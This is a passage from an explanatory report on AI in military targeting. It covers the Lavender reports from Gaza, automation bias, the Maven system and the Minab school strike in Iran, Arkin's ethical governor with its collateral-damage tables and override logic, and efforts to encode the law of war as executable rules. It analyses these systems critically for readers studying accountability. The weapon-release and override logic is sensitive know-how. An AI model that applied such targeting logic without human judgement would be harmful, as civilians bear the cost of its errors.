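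At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or roughly ten years of work. An army that wants to strike thousands of people in a few weeks has to find many reviewers, shorten the list or accept very brief checks.

### The military's reply and later reporting

In a statement that the Guardian printed in full, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described what the journalists called Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the legal definitions. The military also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people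 in their homes, and said it assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that ranks people by likely membership could fit both descriptions. The Guardian also published video of a February 2023 lecture in which an officer from the signals intelligence unit 8200 described using machine learning to find people who resembled known Hamas members. He said that people made the decisions. The lecture supports the claim that such a tool existed, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked its output in October 2023.

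The evidence about the civilian limits is now stronger than that about the program. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and seen dozens of military records. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had rarely reached ten. The newspaper also reported that the army later halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October but said its forces had followed the law throughout. That same month, it told the Washington Post that AI tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

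No outside inquiry seems to have had access to Lavender's data or the records of its use. Without them, nobody can say how many people died because the program was wrong and how many died because a commander accepted their deaths in order to hit someone else. But the halved limit shows that the army could change how much it protected civilians without retraining anything.

### Automation bias

Officers who approve the recommendations on a screen may be showing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias weakens people's ability to control the system they supervise. The paper compares the US Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and treats the bias partly as a habit that an organisation can teach.

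The bias can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, these students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without the aid. Many also followed the aid when it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted.

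National security decisions might be different, because people may grow more cautious about a machine's advice when the stakes rise. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from a human or an AI aid described as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the aid's description also affected the results.

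An operator who has just taken a short course on a new system could well be in that middle group. This is a guess, because the participants were members of the public and their mistakes about aircraft killed no one. Repeating the experiment with serving officers, under time pressure and with a commander waiting, would be more informative.

In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes this largely to automation bias, because Aegis displayed the airliner with a fighter's symbol and the crew believed it. But the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. More reliance on the system's altitude reading might have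 saved the airliner. The crew seem to have believed the part of the display that fitted their fears. The article also discusses this tendency, confirmation bias, and blames it for two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan.

The officers in the Gaza reports described an army that had measured an error rate of about 10 per cent, accepted it and told reviewers they needn't look further. This differs from simple automation bias, in which a reviewer tries to check a target and fails. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would help with that bias but wouldn't do much about the army's order.

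### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that Google's employees had objected to, had by then grown into the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. It combines more than 150 data sources into one picture of the battlefield. In a demonstration described in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting task, compared the available forces and presented the commander with options.

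US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it used AI but wouldn't name the products. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the operations, the products included Maven and Anthropic's language model, Claude. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for the command, said the programs first screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, and called them "tools, to assist human experts". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

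No public evidence contradicts Cooper on that point. What those people knew when they decided is a harder question, and most of the evidence about it comes from one strike on the first day.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. Some analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

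At first, people suspected that AI was at fault. In March, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and others who knew of the campaign in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over many years. He thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school by searching the internet.

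But Bloomberg later found that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on a combination of flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports. Some staff at Central Command had over-relied on Maven by expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in it, and that nothing showed its software had been at fault. After the strike, the company reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence on a target and looks for reasons to disqualify the target.

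The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People made the original mistake and left it uncorrected for years. Then, if Bloomberg's sources are right, other people relied on the software for a check it wasn't built to make. In van de Poel's terms, they assumed Maven embodied a value, the protection of civilians against stale data, that nobody had designed into it. Skitka's students made a similar mistake when they took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

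Commanders and officials had also made choices that left less time and fewer people to catch mistakes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for final checks on targets. Hegseth had cut the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site, because the rules didn't require it. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the department hadn't fully implemented any of its required measures to reduce civilian harm, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). These choices helped determine which mistakes would get through, even though Maven's code stayed the same.

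Much of this rests on anonymous officials. By mid-October the Pentagon still hadn't released its report, and advisers to Hegseth had told staff that they planned to withhold it until after the November elections. A UN fact-finding mission did publish its conclusions, and it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission judged that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

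### The moral crumple zone

The humans blamed in Albergotti's headline include both an analyst who misread an image and a defence secretary who removed the reviewers. When investigators choose between such people, they often blame the nearest operator, even though the operator had little control over what the automated system did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

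Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In the Air France case, the speed sensors iced up over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also taken away much of their practice at manual flying, and it returned control to them when their speed readings were unreliable.

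The officer who reviewed Lavender's names for 20 seconds fits the description closely. He had the formal authority to reject a target but neither the time nor any instruction to find out whether he should. If an inquiry asks who approved a particular strike, it could use the log to trace the approval to him. The staff at Central Command might end up in the same position. "Some personnel relied too much on the AI" may well be true, but it's also a convenient finding for anyone who set the deadline or cut the staff. Crootof argues for looking at the institution. Crootof also wants ways to compensate civilians for wartime accidents even when nobody has committed a crime, which might give leaders a reason to prevent such accidents.

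Some operators do have time and training, get a clear warning, and ignore it. Calling them crumple zones would excuse them too easily. People can also blame the software to protect everybody else, which Crootof fears will happen if investigators confirm that AI played a part at Minab. Thompson's test of what each person ought to have known applies here too, but a fair inquiry would also have to ask who decided how much time they had to find out.

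### More time for judgement, or less?

Supporters say these systems give people more time to think. The best example from the Iran war is in warning pilots of threats, not in choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. A pilot who learns of a missile battery that much sooner has more choices. Better information could protect civilians too. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. A program that recognised a school or a wedding party would prevent some of those cases.

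Whether it leaves more time for judgement about targets depends on what commanders do with the time saved. Imagine a staff with 100 hours of analysts' time a day. Each target takes 90 minutes of gathering information and 30 minutes of checking it, so the staff can handle 50 targets. New software cuts the gathering to ten minutes. The commander now has several options:

| Targets per day | Gathering, per target | Checking, per target |
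|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 150 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The software more than triples the time for checking when there are 50 targets, but cuts it by two-thirds when there are 300. Supporters and critics could both be accurately describing the same program used at different tempos.

Judging by the numbers from Iran, commanders seem to have used much of the saving to increase tempo. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that armed forces were using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Commanders can have good reasons to hurry, such as destroying missiles before the other side launches them, but those reasons are weaker for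 a building that had been on a list for years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, made this distinction to Bloomberg and added that the United States had chosen when to begin the war.

Better detection doesn't guarantee better identification either. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software spotted a vehicle that American forces had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor said the men inside were farm workers on their way home, and two of them died. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the attack and also finds no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The analysis can't isolate the software's effect, partly because the military hasn't disclosed which strikes used it. The first Trump administration had also loosened the rules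 for strikes in Somalia some months before Maven arrived, so any rise in civilian deaths could have come from the rules, the software or both.

Even if Maven identified every object correctly, commanders would still have to decide how long people should spend on each recommendation and whether they could reject one without delaying the operation. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. The software has probably improved since. Central Command has announced how many targets it struck in Iran, but it doesn't seem to have said how many of Maven's recommendations its staff rejected. The number of rejections would be better evidence of whether anyone was exercising judgement.

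## How have engineers tried to write the law of war into code?

A reviewer who has 20 seconds for each target can't check much, and an autonomous weapon may have no reviewer at all. Some engineers have therefore tried to turn parts of the law of war and the rules of engagement into conditions that a program tests before a weapon can fire. The best-known result is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor. With funding from the US Army Research Office, his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a prototype running in simulation by 2009.

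Arkin named the ethical governor after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. A robot's controller is the software that proposes what the robot should do next. The ethical governor sits between the controller and the motors and weapons that carry out the action. It can block or change an attack that the controller proposes, but it never proposes one.

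In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan give one reason to hope that such a robot could do better than soldiers. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it put civilians ahead of its own survival. The Patriot crew in Kuwait fired at the Tornado in what it believed was self-defence, whereas an unmanned battery could have waited without risking a crew. But designers don't have to build robots this way, as the three acknowledge, and an army may not want to lose an expensive machine.

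### The test for permission to fire

Let ρ stand for the action that the controller proposes. The formal requirement is that the robot must never carry out a ρ that belongs to the set of unethical lethal actions. When the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor therefore has two possible outputs:

- ρ, if it belongs to the set of permissible lethal actions
- the null response, meaning no attack, if it doesn't

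Nobody can list every permissible attack in advance, so the program uses stored constraints to determine whether a particular attack is permissible. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. It has a plain-language description for people, a logical formula for the program, and a switch that turns it on or off.

The prototype describes its rule on cultural property as a ban on attacking buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and similar purposes. The formula is TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark, so the prohibition applies when the program has identified a target and the target is close to a landmark. This is broader than the law, which protects the building but not enemy soldiers who happen to be near it, and which makes an exception for a building that the enemy has turned to military use. Whoever translated the text chose to be cautious, and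 somebody also had to decide how many metres count as close.

Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the program's long-term memory from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two separate authorisations. The rules of engagement stay in short-term memory for one mission. They can add prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission area, and they supply the obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

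The governor combines the two types as follows:

- **Permission to fire = no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation applies**

Arkin and colleagues require an obligation to attack, not just permission, because it makes responsibility easier to trace. The robot can't pick among lawful targets by itself, so somebody must have ordered attacks on that class of target. The law usually permits a soldier to attack without requiring it, so a soldier can decide not to shoot, out of pity or because something looks wrong. The formula doesn't allow for that decision, and only an operator who is watching can make it.

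If the staff forget to include an obligation, the robot holds fire when they wanted it to attack. But if the person encoding the law forgets to include a prohibition, the robot can attack someone it should have spared, as long as the attack matches an obligation. Civilians' safety therefore depends mostly on how complete the list of prohibitions is.

### From the camera to the weapon

Suppose the drone watching the road has a governor, and the drone's controller proposes to attack a truck. The perception software classifies the truck, for example as a "combatant", and gives a measure of certainty. If the certainty is above a threshold that people set before the mission, the program records TargetDiscriminated as true. The rules then use only that statement, so they treat a truck that barely passes the threshold like one that passes easily. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen also didn't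 show how certain the classification was.

The program adds other statements about the scene, for example that the truck is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission allows attacks) or near a hospital. It recalculates all of them each time the controller proposes an action.

Next, the program collects the active constraints and tests the prohibitions. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and the robot continues its mission. The governor also passes the reason to the planning software, which can look for another course of action, and the design calls for notifying the operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm calls for the robot to alert friendly forces so they can take the person prisoner. If no prohibition applies, the program tests the obligations.

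An attack that passes both tests goes to the collateral damage estimator, which searches for a weapon and a release position. The prototype used invented figures for each weapon. Against a small convoy, a chain gun had a 2 per cent chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20 per cent and a 500-pound GBU-12 guided bomb 90 per cent. In these figures, the danger to civilians extended 20 feet from the missile's point of impact and 2,000 feet from the bomb's.

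The program starts with the most effective weapon, here the bomb. It tries every release position from which the bomb would destroy the target and discards those that break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates the "carnage", a total that includes damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly troops. To add these up, somebody has to decide how much a building counts against a life. The program keeps the position with the least carnage. If the carnage is still too high, it moves on to a less effective weapon, and if no weapon gives an acceptable result, the governor blocks the attack.

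The order in which the program tries weapons contains a value judgement. The program stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, so if the bomb's best position is acceptable, it never calculates whether the missile would kill fewer people. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons to minimise civilian harm. One reason to start with the bomb is that four missiles fired independently would have only a 59 per cent combined chance of success. But a lawyer who reviewed every constraint would not see this preference, because it comes from the order of the steps in the code.

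The governor uses a table with five levels of military necessity to determine how much collateral damage to allow. It allows none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin's team called the entries purely hypothetical. An army that used such a table would have to assign a level to every target and decide how many deaths count as "low". It could, for example, enter the reported Israeli limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and the governor would enforce that limit just as it would enforce a limit of zero.

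### The cemetery and the convoy

The team demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs over an area with two kill zones. Targets there had a military necessity of 2. The team designed the controller to order an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop.

In one scenario, enemy fighters gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller orders an attack, but the governor blocks it because the program finds that the target is close to a cultural landmark. Arkin and colleagues based the scenario on the US military's decision not to bomb a Taliban funeral, which the Associated Press reported in September 2006. The governor's output matches that decision, but it depends on the cemetery rather than the funeral. If the fighters had held the funeral in an empty field,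 that prohibition wouldn't have applied.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No rule prohibits the attack itself, and the order to engage enemy convoys creates an obligation to attack. The program then rejects release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It finds one that spares both and permits the attack. The bomb may still kill anyone in the taxi, which counts as low collateral damage at level 2.

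The buildings were safe in the sense that they lay outside the structural damage radius, which was 500 feet in the team's example figures. The radius for civilian casualties was four times as large. The hospital stood close to the convoy, so its patients may well have been within the larger radius. If so, the result depended on assuming that people in an undamaged building are not harmed.

The laboratory's simulation software supplied the aircraft, the weapons, the landscape and the targets. The program also received the facts that soldiers find hardest to establish, such as whether the people in the cemetery were fighters, whether the convoy was hostile and where the hospital was. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption and gave reasons for thinking it would become possible.

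The demonstrations are good evidence that a program can apply such rules to a correct description of a scene, but they don't show how often the description would be correct. If a governor had relied on the outdated database entry for the school in Minab, a rule against attacking schools wouldn't have protected the children inside, because the governor's information about the building would have been false.

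### What the operator accepts before a mission

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that using fully autonomous weapons would be unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for their war crimes. Arkin and colleagues responded by requiring people to accept responsibility explicitly before the robot leaves. They designed a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which controls access to the mission.

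The operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their latest training, and the advisor checks these against a server. The operator then chooses from a list of missions that a commander has approved. The advisor displays the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, and the operator has to accept each before moving on. After each obligation, the advisor shows related cases from the news, with the relevant laws of war. It then displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. At the end, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

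The explanations are supposed to cover why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies combatants and how it will work out a proportionate response. An operator who disagrees with an obligation can refuse the mission. However, operators read the reasons for shooting before every mission but have to remember most of the reasons against it from a training course.

Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to the operator, the people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate the rules into code. They want developers to take responsibility for each constraint before anyone uses it in the field. They note that badly written or badly explained rules of engagement have already contributed to soldiers' deaths and to violations of the law. Their list of responsible people is more complete than most weapons have, but only the operator, who has the least influence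 over the code, has to sign on the screen.

The prototype was only partly finished. In a modest test, one of the experimenters played a new user and checked that the right rules appeared. The test used the cemetery case and a second one, from a video in which an American helicopter crew fires on three men planting a bomb and then receives an order to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the relevant rules on prisoners and the laws of war.

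The screens worked, but the team described its experiments on whether real operators would read them, or turn down a mission because of them, as continuing. There is reason for doubt, since people often accept long contracts without reading them. The typed name could also turn the operator into one of Elish's moral crumple zones, since investigators would find it first. Under Thompson's test of what a person could have known, the name would prove little if the attack went wrong because of the search order in the weapon program.

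### Overrides in each direction

Operators can overrule the governor during the mission. Its answer is stored as a variable that either permits or forbids firing, and an override reverses it:

| Governor's answer | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | Off | Weapon can't fire |
| Don't fire | On | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Off | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | On | Weapon can't fire |

Arkin and colleagues make it much harder to start an attack by overriding the governor than to stop one. To start one, two authorised people must each send a separate coded message, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The screen lists every prohibition the attack would violate, with an explanation, and the operator has to check them off one by one. The program then reports the override to higher authorities, and the design also calls for notifying military lawyers and international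 authorities. A single operator can stop an attack at once, without having to read anything first.

The reasoning comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks leaders may override the rights behind the laws of war only when catastrophe is imminent, and must then bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues conclude that the machine should never break the law, and that humans who decide to break it should have to do so openly. Once they override the robot, it counts as an extension of the soldier, and the decision is entirely theirs. The team also suggests that leaving out the override for firing might be wiser, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

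Removing the override would be safer for civilians near the target, but the governor could then block lawful attacks, because its prohibitions can be broader than the law, as the cemetery rule is, and its map can be out of date. A platoon might come under fire from a building that the map still shows as a clinic, years after the clinic closed. People who override the governor to help the platoon may be correcting a mistake rather than breaking the law. Without an override, they would have to accept the judgement of whoever encoded the rule, even if everyone present disagreed.

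The table also creates a hidden danger if engineers implement it literally. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a truck and the operator switches on the override to stop it. The truck then drives up to a hospital. The governor recalculates and forbids the attack, but the override is still on and reverses that decision, so the operator's order to stop becomes permission to attack beside a hospital. Arkin and colleagues elsewhere describe the stop as setting the permission to false, which is safe if it stays false. A separate stop switch would be safer still. The order to make the Patriot launchers ready in Iraq carried a similar hidden danger.

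### Rules with exceptions

In Arkin's scheme, any prohibition overrides every obligation. Ordinary rules usually have exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. Researchers who work on civilian robots have developed a format for such rules called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built software that enforces SLEEC rules while a robot is working.

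Their example is a care robot, not a weapon. It helps diabetes patients with exercise and meals at a rehabilitation centre, under nine rules. One of them applies during training sessions:

- If the patient isn't exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient.
- Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen how the patient would like to continue.
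- Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The order of the exceptions matters because, in the formal version, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold too. Suppose a patient finishes every repetition and then hurts a knee. The exception for too few repetitions doesn't hold, so the program never gets as far as the nurse, and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot wouldn't interrupt sessions unnecessarily, and they say other parts of the robot's software should deal with severe problems.

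A military author could make the same choice by accident. Suppose the drone is told to attack a hostile truck, unless the truck is within 200 metres of a clinic, in which case follow it, unless it is carrying wounded people, in which case leave it alone. Under the nested logic, this rule protects the wounded only near a clinic, though most readers would think it protects them everywhere.

The software has three main parts. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the room is too warm" (26 degrees or more, a threshold that somebody chose). An enforcer works out which obligation applies. An executor turns the obligation into tasks, which take priority over the robot's existing plans. The software can therefore make the robot do something, such as call a nurse, whereas the ethical governor mainly blocks or adjusts attacks. People can also replace the rules without rewriting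 the rest of the robot's software, which would suit rules of engagement that change from week to week.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software on 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and it gave the expected obligation every time. The check added 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104. As with Arkin's governor, a test program supplied the conditions directly, so the robot didn't have to perceive anything. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the perfect score shows that the software applies the rules correctly but not that the rules are good. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, although that version didn't yet handle time limits.

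When the team tested artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, the rule engine's running time roughly quadrupled each time the number of clauses doubled. This hardly matters for nine rules, but it could matter for an armed force that tried to encode a whole manual on the law of war and needed an answer in a fraction of a second.

To check the content of the rules, the researchers interviewed four academics who had published on this approach, but no patients or nurses. The four suggested useful changes, including a rule for patients who complain of being tired, but they disagreed about why the robot should refuse to share a patient's data without consent. One thought the law required the refusal, while two others thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The researchers adopted the legal explanation. The robot behaves the same either way, but anyone who later has to weigh this rule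 against another might well treat a legal duty differently from a patient's wishes.

### Mission plans as executable legal documents

Engineers write the constraints in these systems as software, after reading a legal text or talking to experts. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose making the legal document itself executable, so that the text and the software are no longer separate. Most of their paper is about AI agents in business and government, but they also apply the idea to armed forces.

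Under the proposal, an authority would register each AI system and link it to an identified legal person, such as a defence ministry. The system would operate under "smart legal instruments", documents that pair ordinary legal text with clauses a program can execute. Before the system acts, a component called the legal interlock tests the action against those clauses. It can allow the action, refuse it or send it to a named person for a decision. In some cases it passes the question to a central server that has more information.

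For a military system, the instruments would include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the plan for each mission. A planner would write the plan in the usual format for orders and add executable clauses to it. Each clause would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. An officer's ordinary approval of the plan would also put the clauses into force, and the record would name that officer. The people who approve a mission would then be signing the same document that the machine follows, which would solve a problem present at every stage from requirement to use. They would still have to read the prose and the code closely enough to see whether each clause matches the paragraph beside it.

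The example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where radio links often fail. Four of the plan's clauses run on a chip inside the drone, and two run on the central server. The chip checks each manoeuvre and blocks any that the plan doesn't allow, even when the link is down. When the link returns, the drone sends back a record of its decisions, and the server applies the other two clauses.

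A commander can't cancel a drone's mission while the communications link is down. Blycha and colleagues deal with this by letting the drone's authority expire at limits that people set beforehand, such as an area or a length of time. The choice of limit is a value judgement. If an armed drone is allowed to operate for 30 minutes without contact and the link fails at launch, a commander who learns after one minute that there are civilians in the area may have to wait another 29 minutes for its authority to expire. A five-minute limit would shorten that wait but would also end many missions unnecessarily.

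Commanders could also require two people, such as a commander and a legal officer, to approve certain kinds of attack, each through a separate interlock. Arkin's design requires two people only when someone wants to fire against the rules. This design could require them for attacks that follow the rules, which would catch more mistakes but take longer.

Very little of the military part exists yet. Blycha and colleagues cite a provisional patent application for the hardware enforcement, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Simulations on a supercomputer are comparing the harm that AI agents cause with and without a version of the general system, but the team hasn't published the results or any measurements of the delay the interlock adds. The team describes its statements that the architecture prevents certain failures "by construction" as design claims, which still need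 a formal specification and an analysis of how an attacker might defeat the architecture.

Its central idea is that the responsible person writes down a judgement in advance and the machine applies it later, faster than any person could. Blycha and colleagues compare this to an investor setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. They accept that whoever writes a clause may leave out something that turns out to matter, and that the interlock won't restrain the system on any point the clauses omit. For standards that depend on context, they would add a separate program to assess an action against the ordinary-language text, and send doubtful cases to a person.

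Some parts of an order, such as "Stay within this valley until 18:00", would convert into clauses with almost no loss of meaning. The commander's intent is harder to convert, because commanders write it for situations that the plan didn't foresee. A clause that states in advance what the intent requires in each case is another part of the plan. Whether any set of clauses could replace the intent depends on how far people can specify moral judgement before they know the situation.

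## Can moral judgement in war be specified in advance?

"Don't attack anyone who is surrendering" is among the clearest rules in the law of war, and a programmer could quickly add it to the drone's prohibitions. People doubt that software could obey such rules for several reasons, which they often fail to separate. One is that the program can't tell when someone is surrendering, and better cameras might fix that. Cameras wouldn't help with a case that nobody imagined when writing the rule, or with a rule that requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage. Some philosophers go further and think no set of rules could reproduce how a decent person decides whether to kill.

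### Recognising a surrender

The law protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British organisation Article 36, lists them as people in the enemy's power, people defenceless because of wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and people who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target isn't one of them.

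Arkin's ethical governor could store this as a prohibition that applies whenever the statement "target has surrendered" is true, but another program has to work out whether it is true. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that a robot's sensors might establish that something is human but not much more. He gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it isn't friendly. The Harpy can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

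Part of this objection is out of date. Sharkey thought that limited visual discrimination in narrow conditions might arrive within fifty years, and software can already describe much of what a photograph shows, including a man with his hands up. But recognising a surrender also requires knowledge of the circumstances. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloth at an American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship's guns, and the crew watching the video understood them. The crew knew that the island had been under fire and that its defenders had good reason to give up. A program would need some of that background to tell a surrender from washing on a line, or from a trick.

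How much this matters also depends on what the machine replaces. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), who object to autonomous weapons mainly on other grounds, accept that ordinary bombing often gives nobody a chance to surrender either. A robot that clears trenches would need to recognise surrender far more often than one that replaces a bomb. Testers could at least measure how often each misjudges whether someone is surrendering.

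### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even if the drone perceives everything correctly, its rules may not settle what to do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general terms "open texture". He thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't made up their minds about cases they never imagined. When a toy car does turn up, somebody has to choose between quiet in the park and the child's fun.

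The law of war is full of such terms. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing a rifle counts, but it's unclear whether a teenager takes a direct part by photographing a passing convoy and posting the picture in a group chat that soldiers read. The 1977 protocol was written before phones could do this. Sharkey adds that the protocol defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant, which doesn't give a programmer any features for a machine to detect.

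Deciding which objects may be attacked raises the same problem. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, thought the legal definition of a military objective worked in simple cases. It said everyone would agree that a munitions factory is a military objective and an empty church is not, but opinions may differ about a railway or telephone network that soldiers and civilians share. When the Red Cross proposed a list of military objectives in 1956, it planned for experts to review the list at least every ten years. A list programmed into a weapon would also go out of date, and the people using the weapon might not know what was on it.

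Even a precise term can miss the purpose of a rule. Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, gives an example in *LAWS and the Law* (2022). The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters also used them to recover weapons. That is consistent with the wording, but a wounded man in an unmarked car needs help as much as one in an ambulance. A programmer who tells a drone to look for a red cross is, perhaps unknowingly, putting the rule's wording ahead of its purpose.

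More clauses would help with the cases people have thought of, though each one adds general words of its own. Soldiers face the same gaps, so this doesn't show that software must do worse. But a soldier may notice that the rule doesn't fit and radio for advice. A program applies whichever category scores highest, and its log may show nothing unusual.

### How many civilians is "excessive"?

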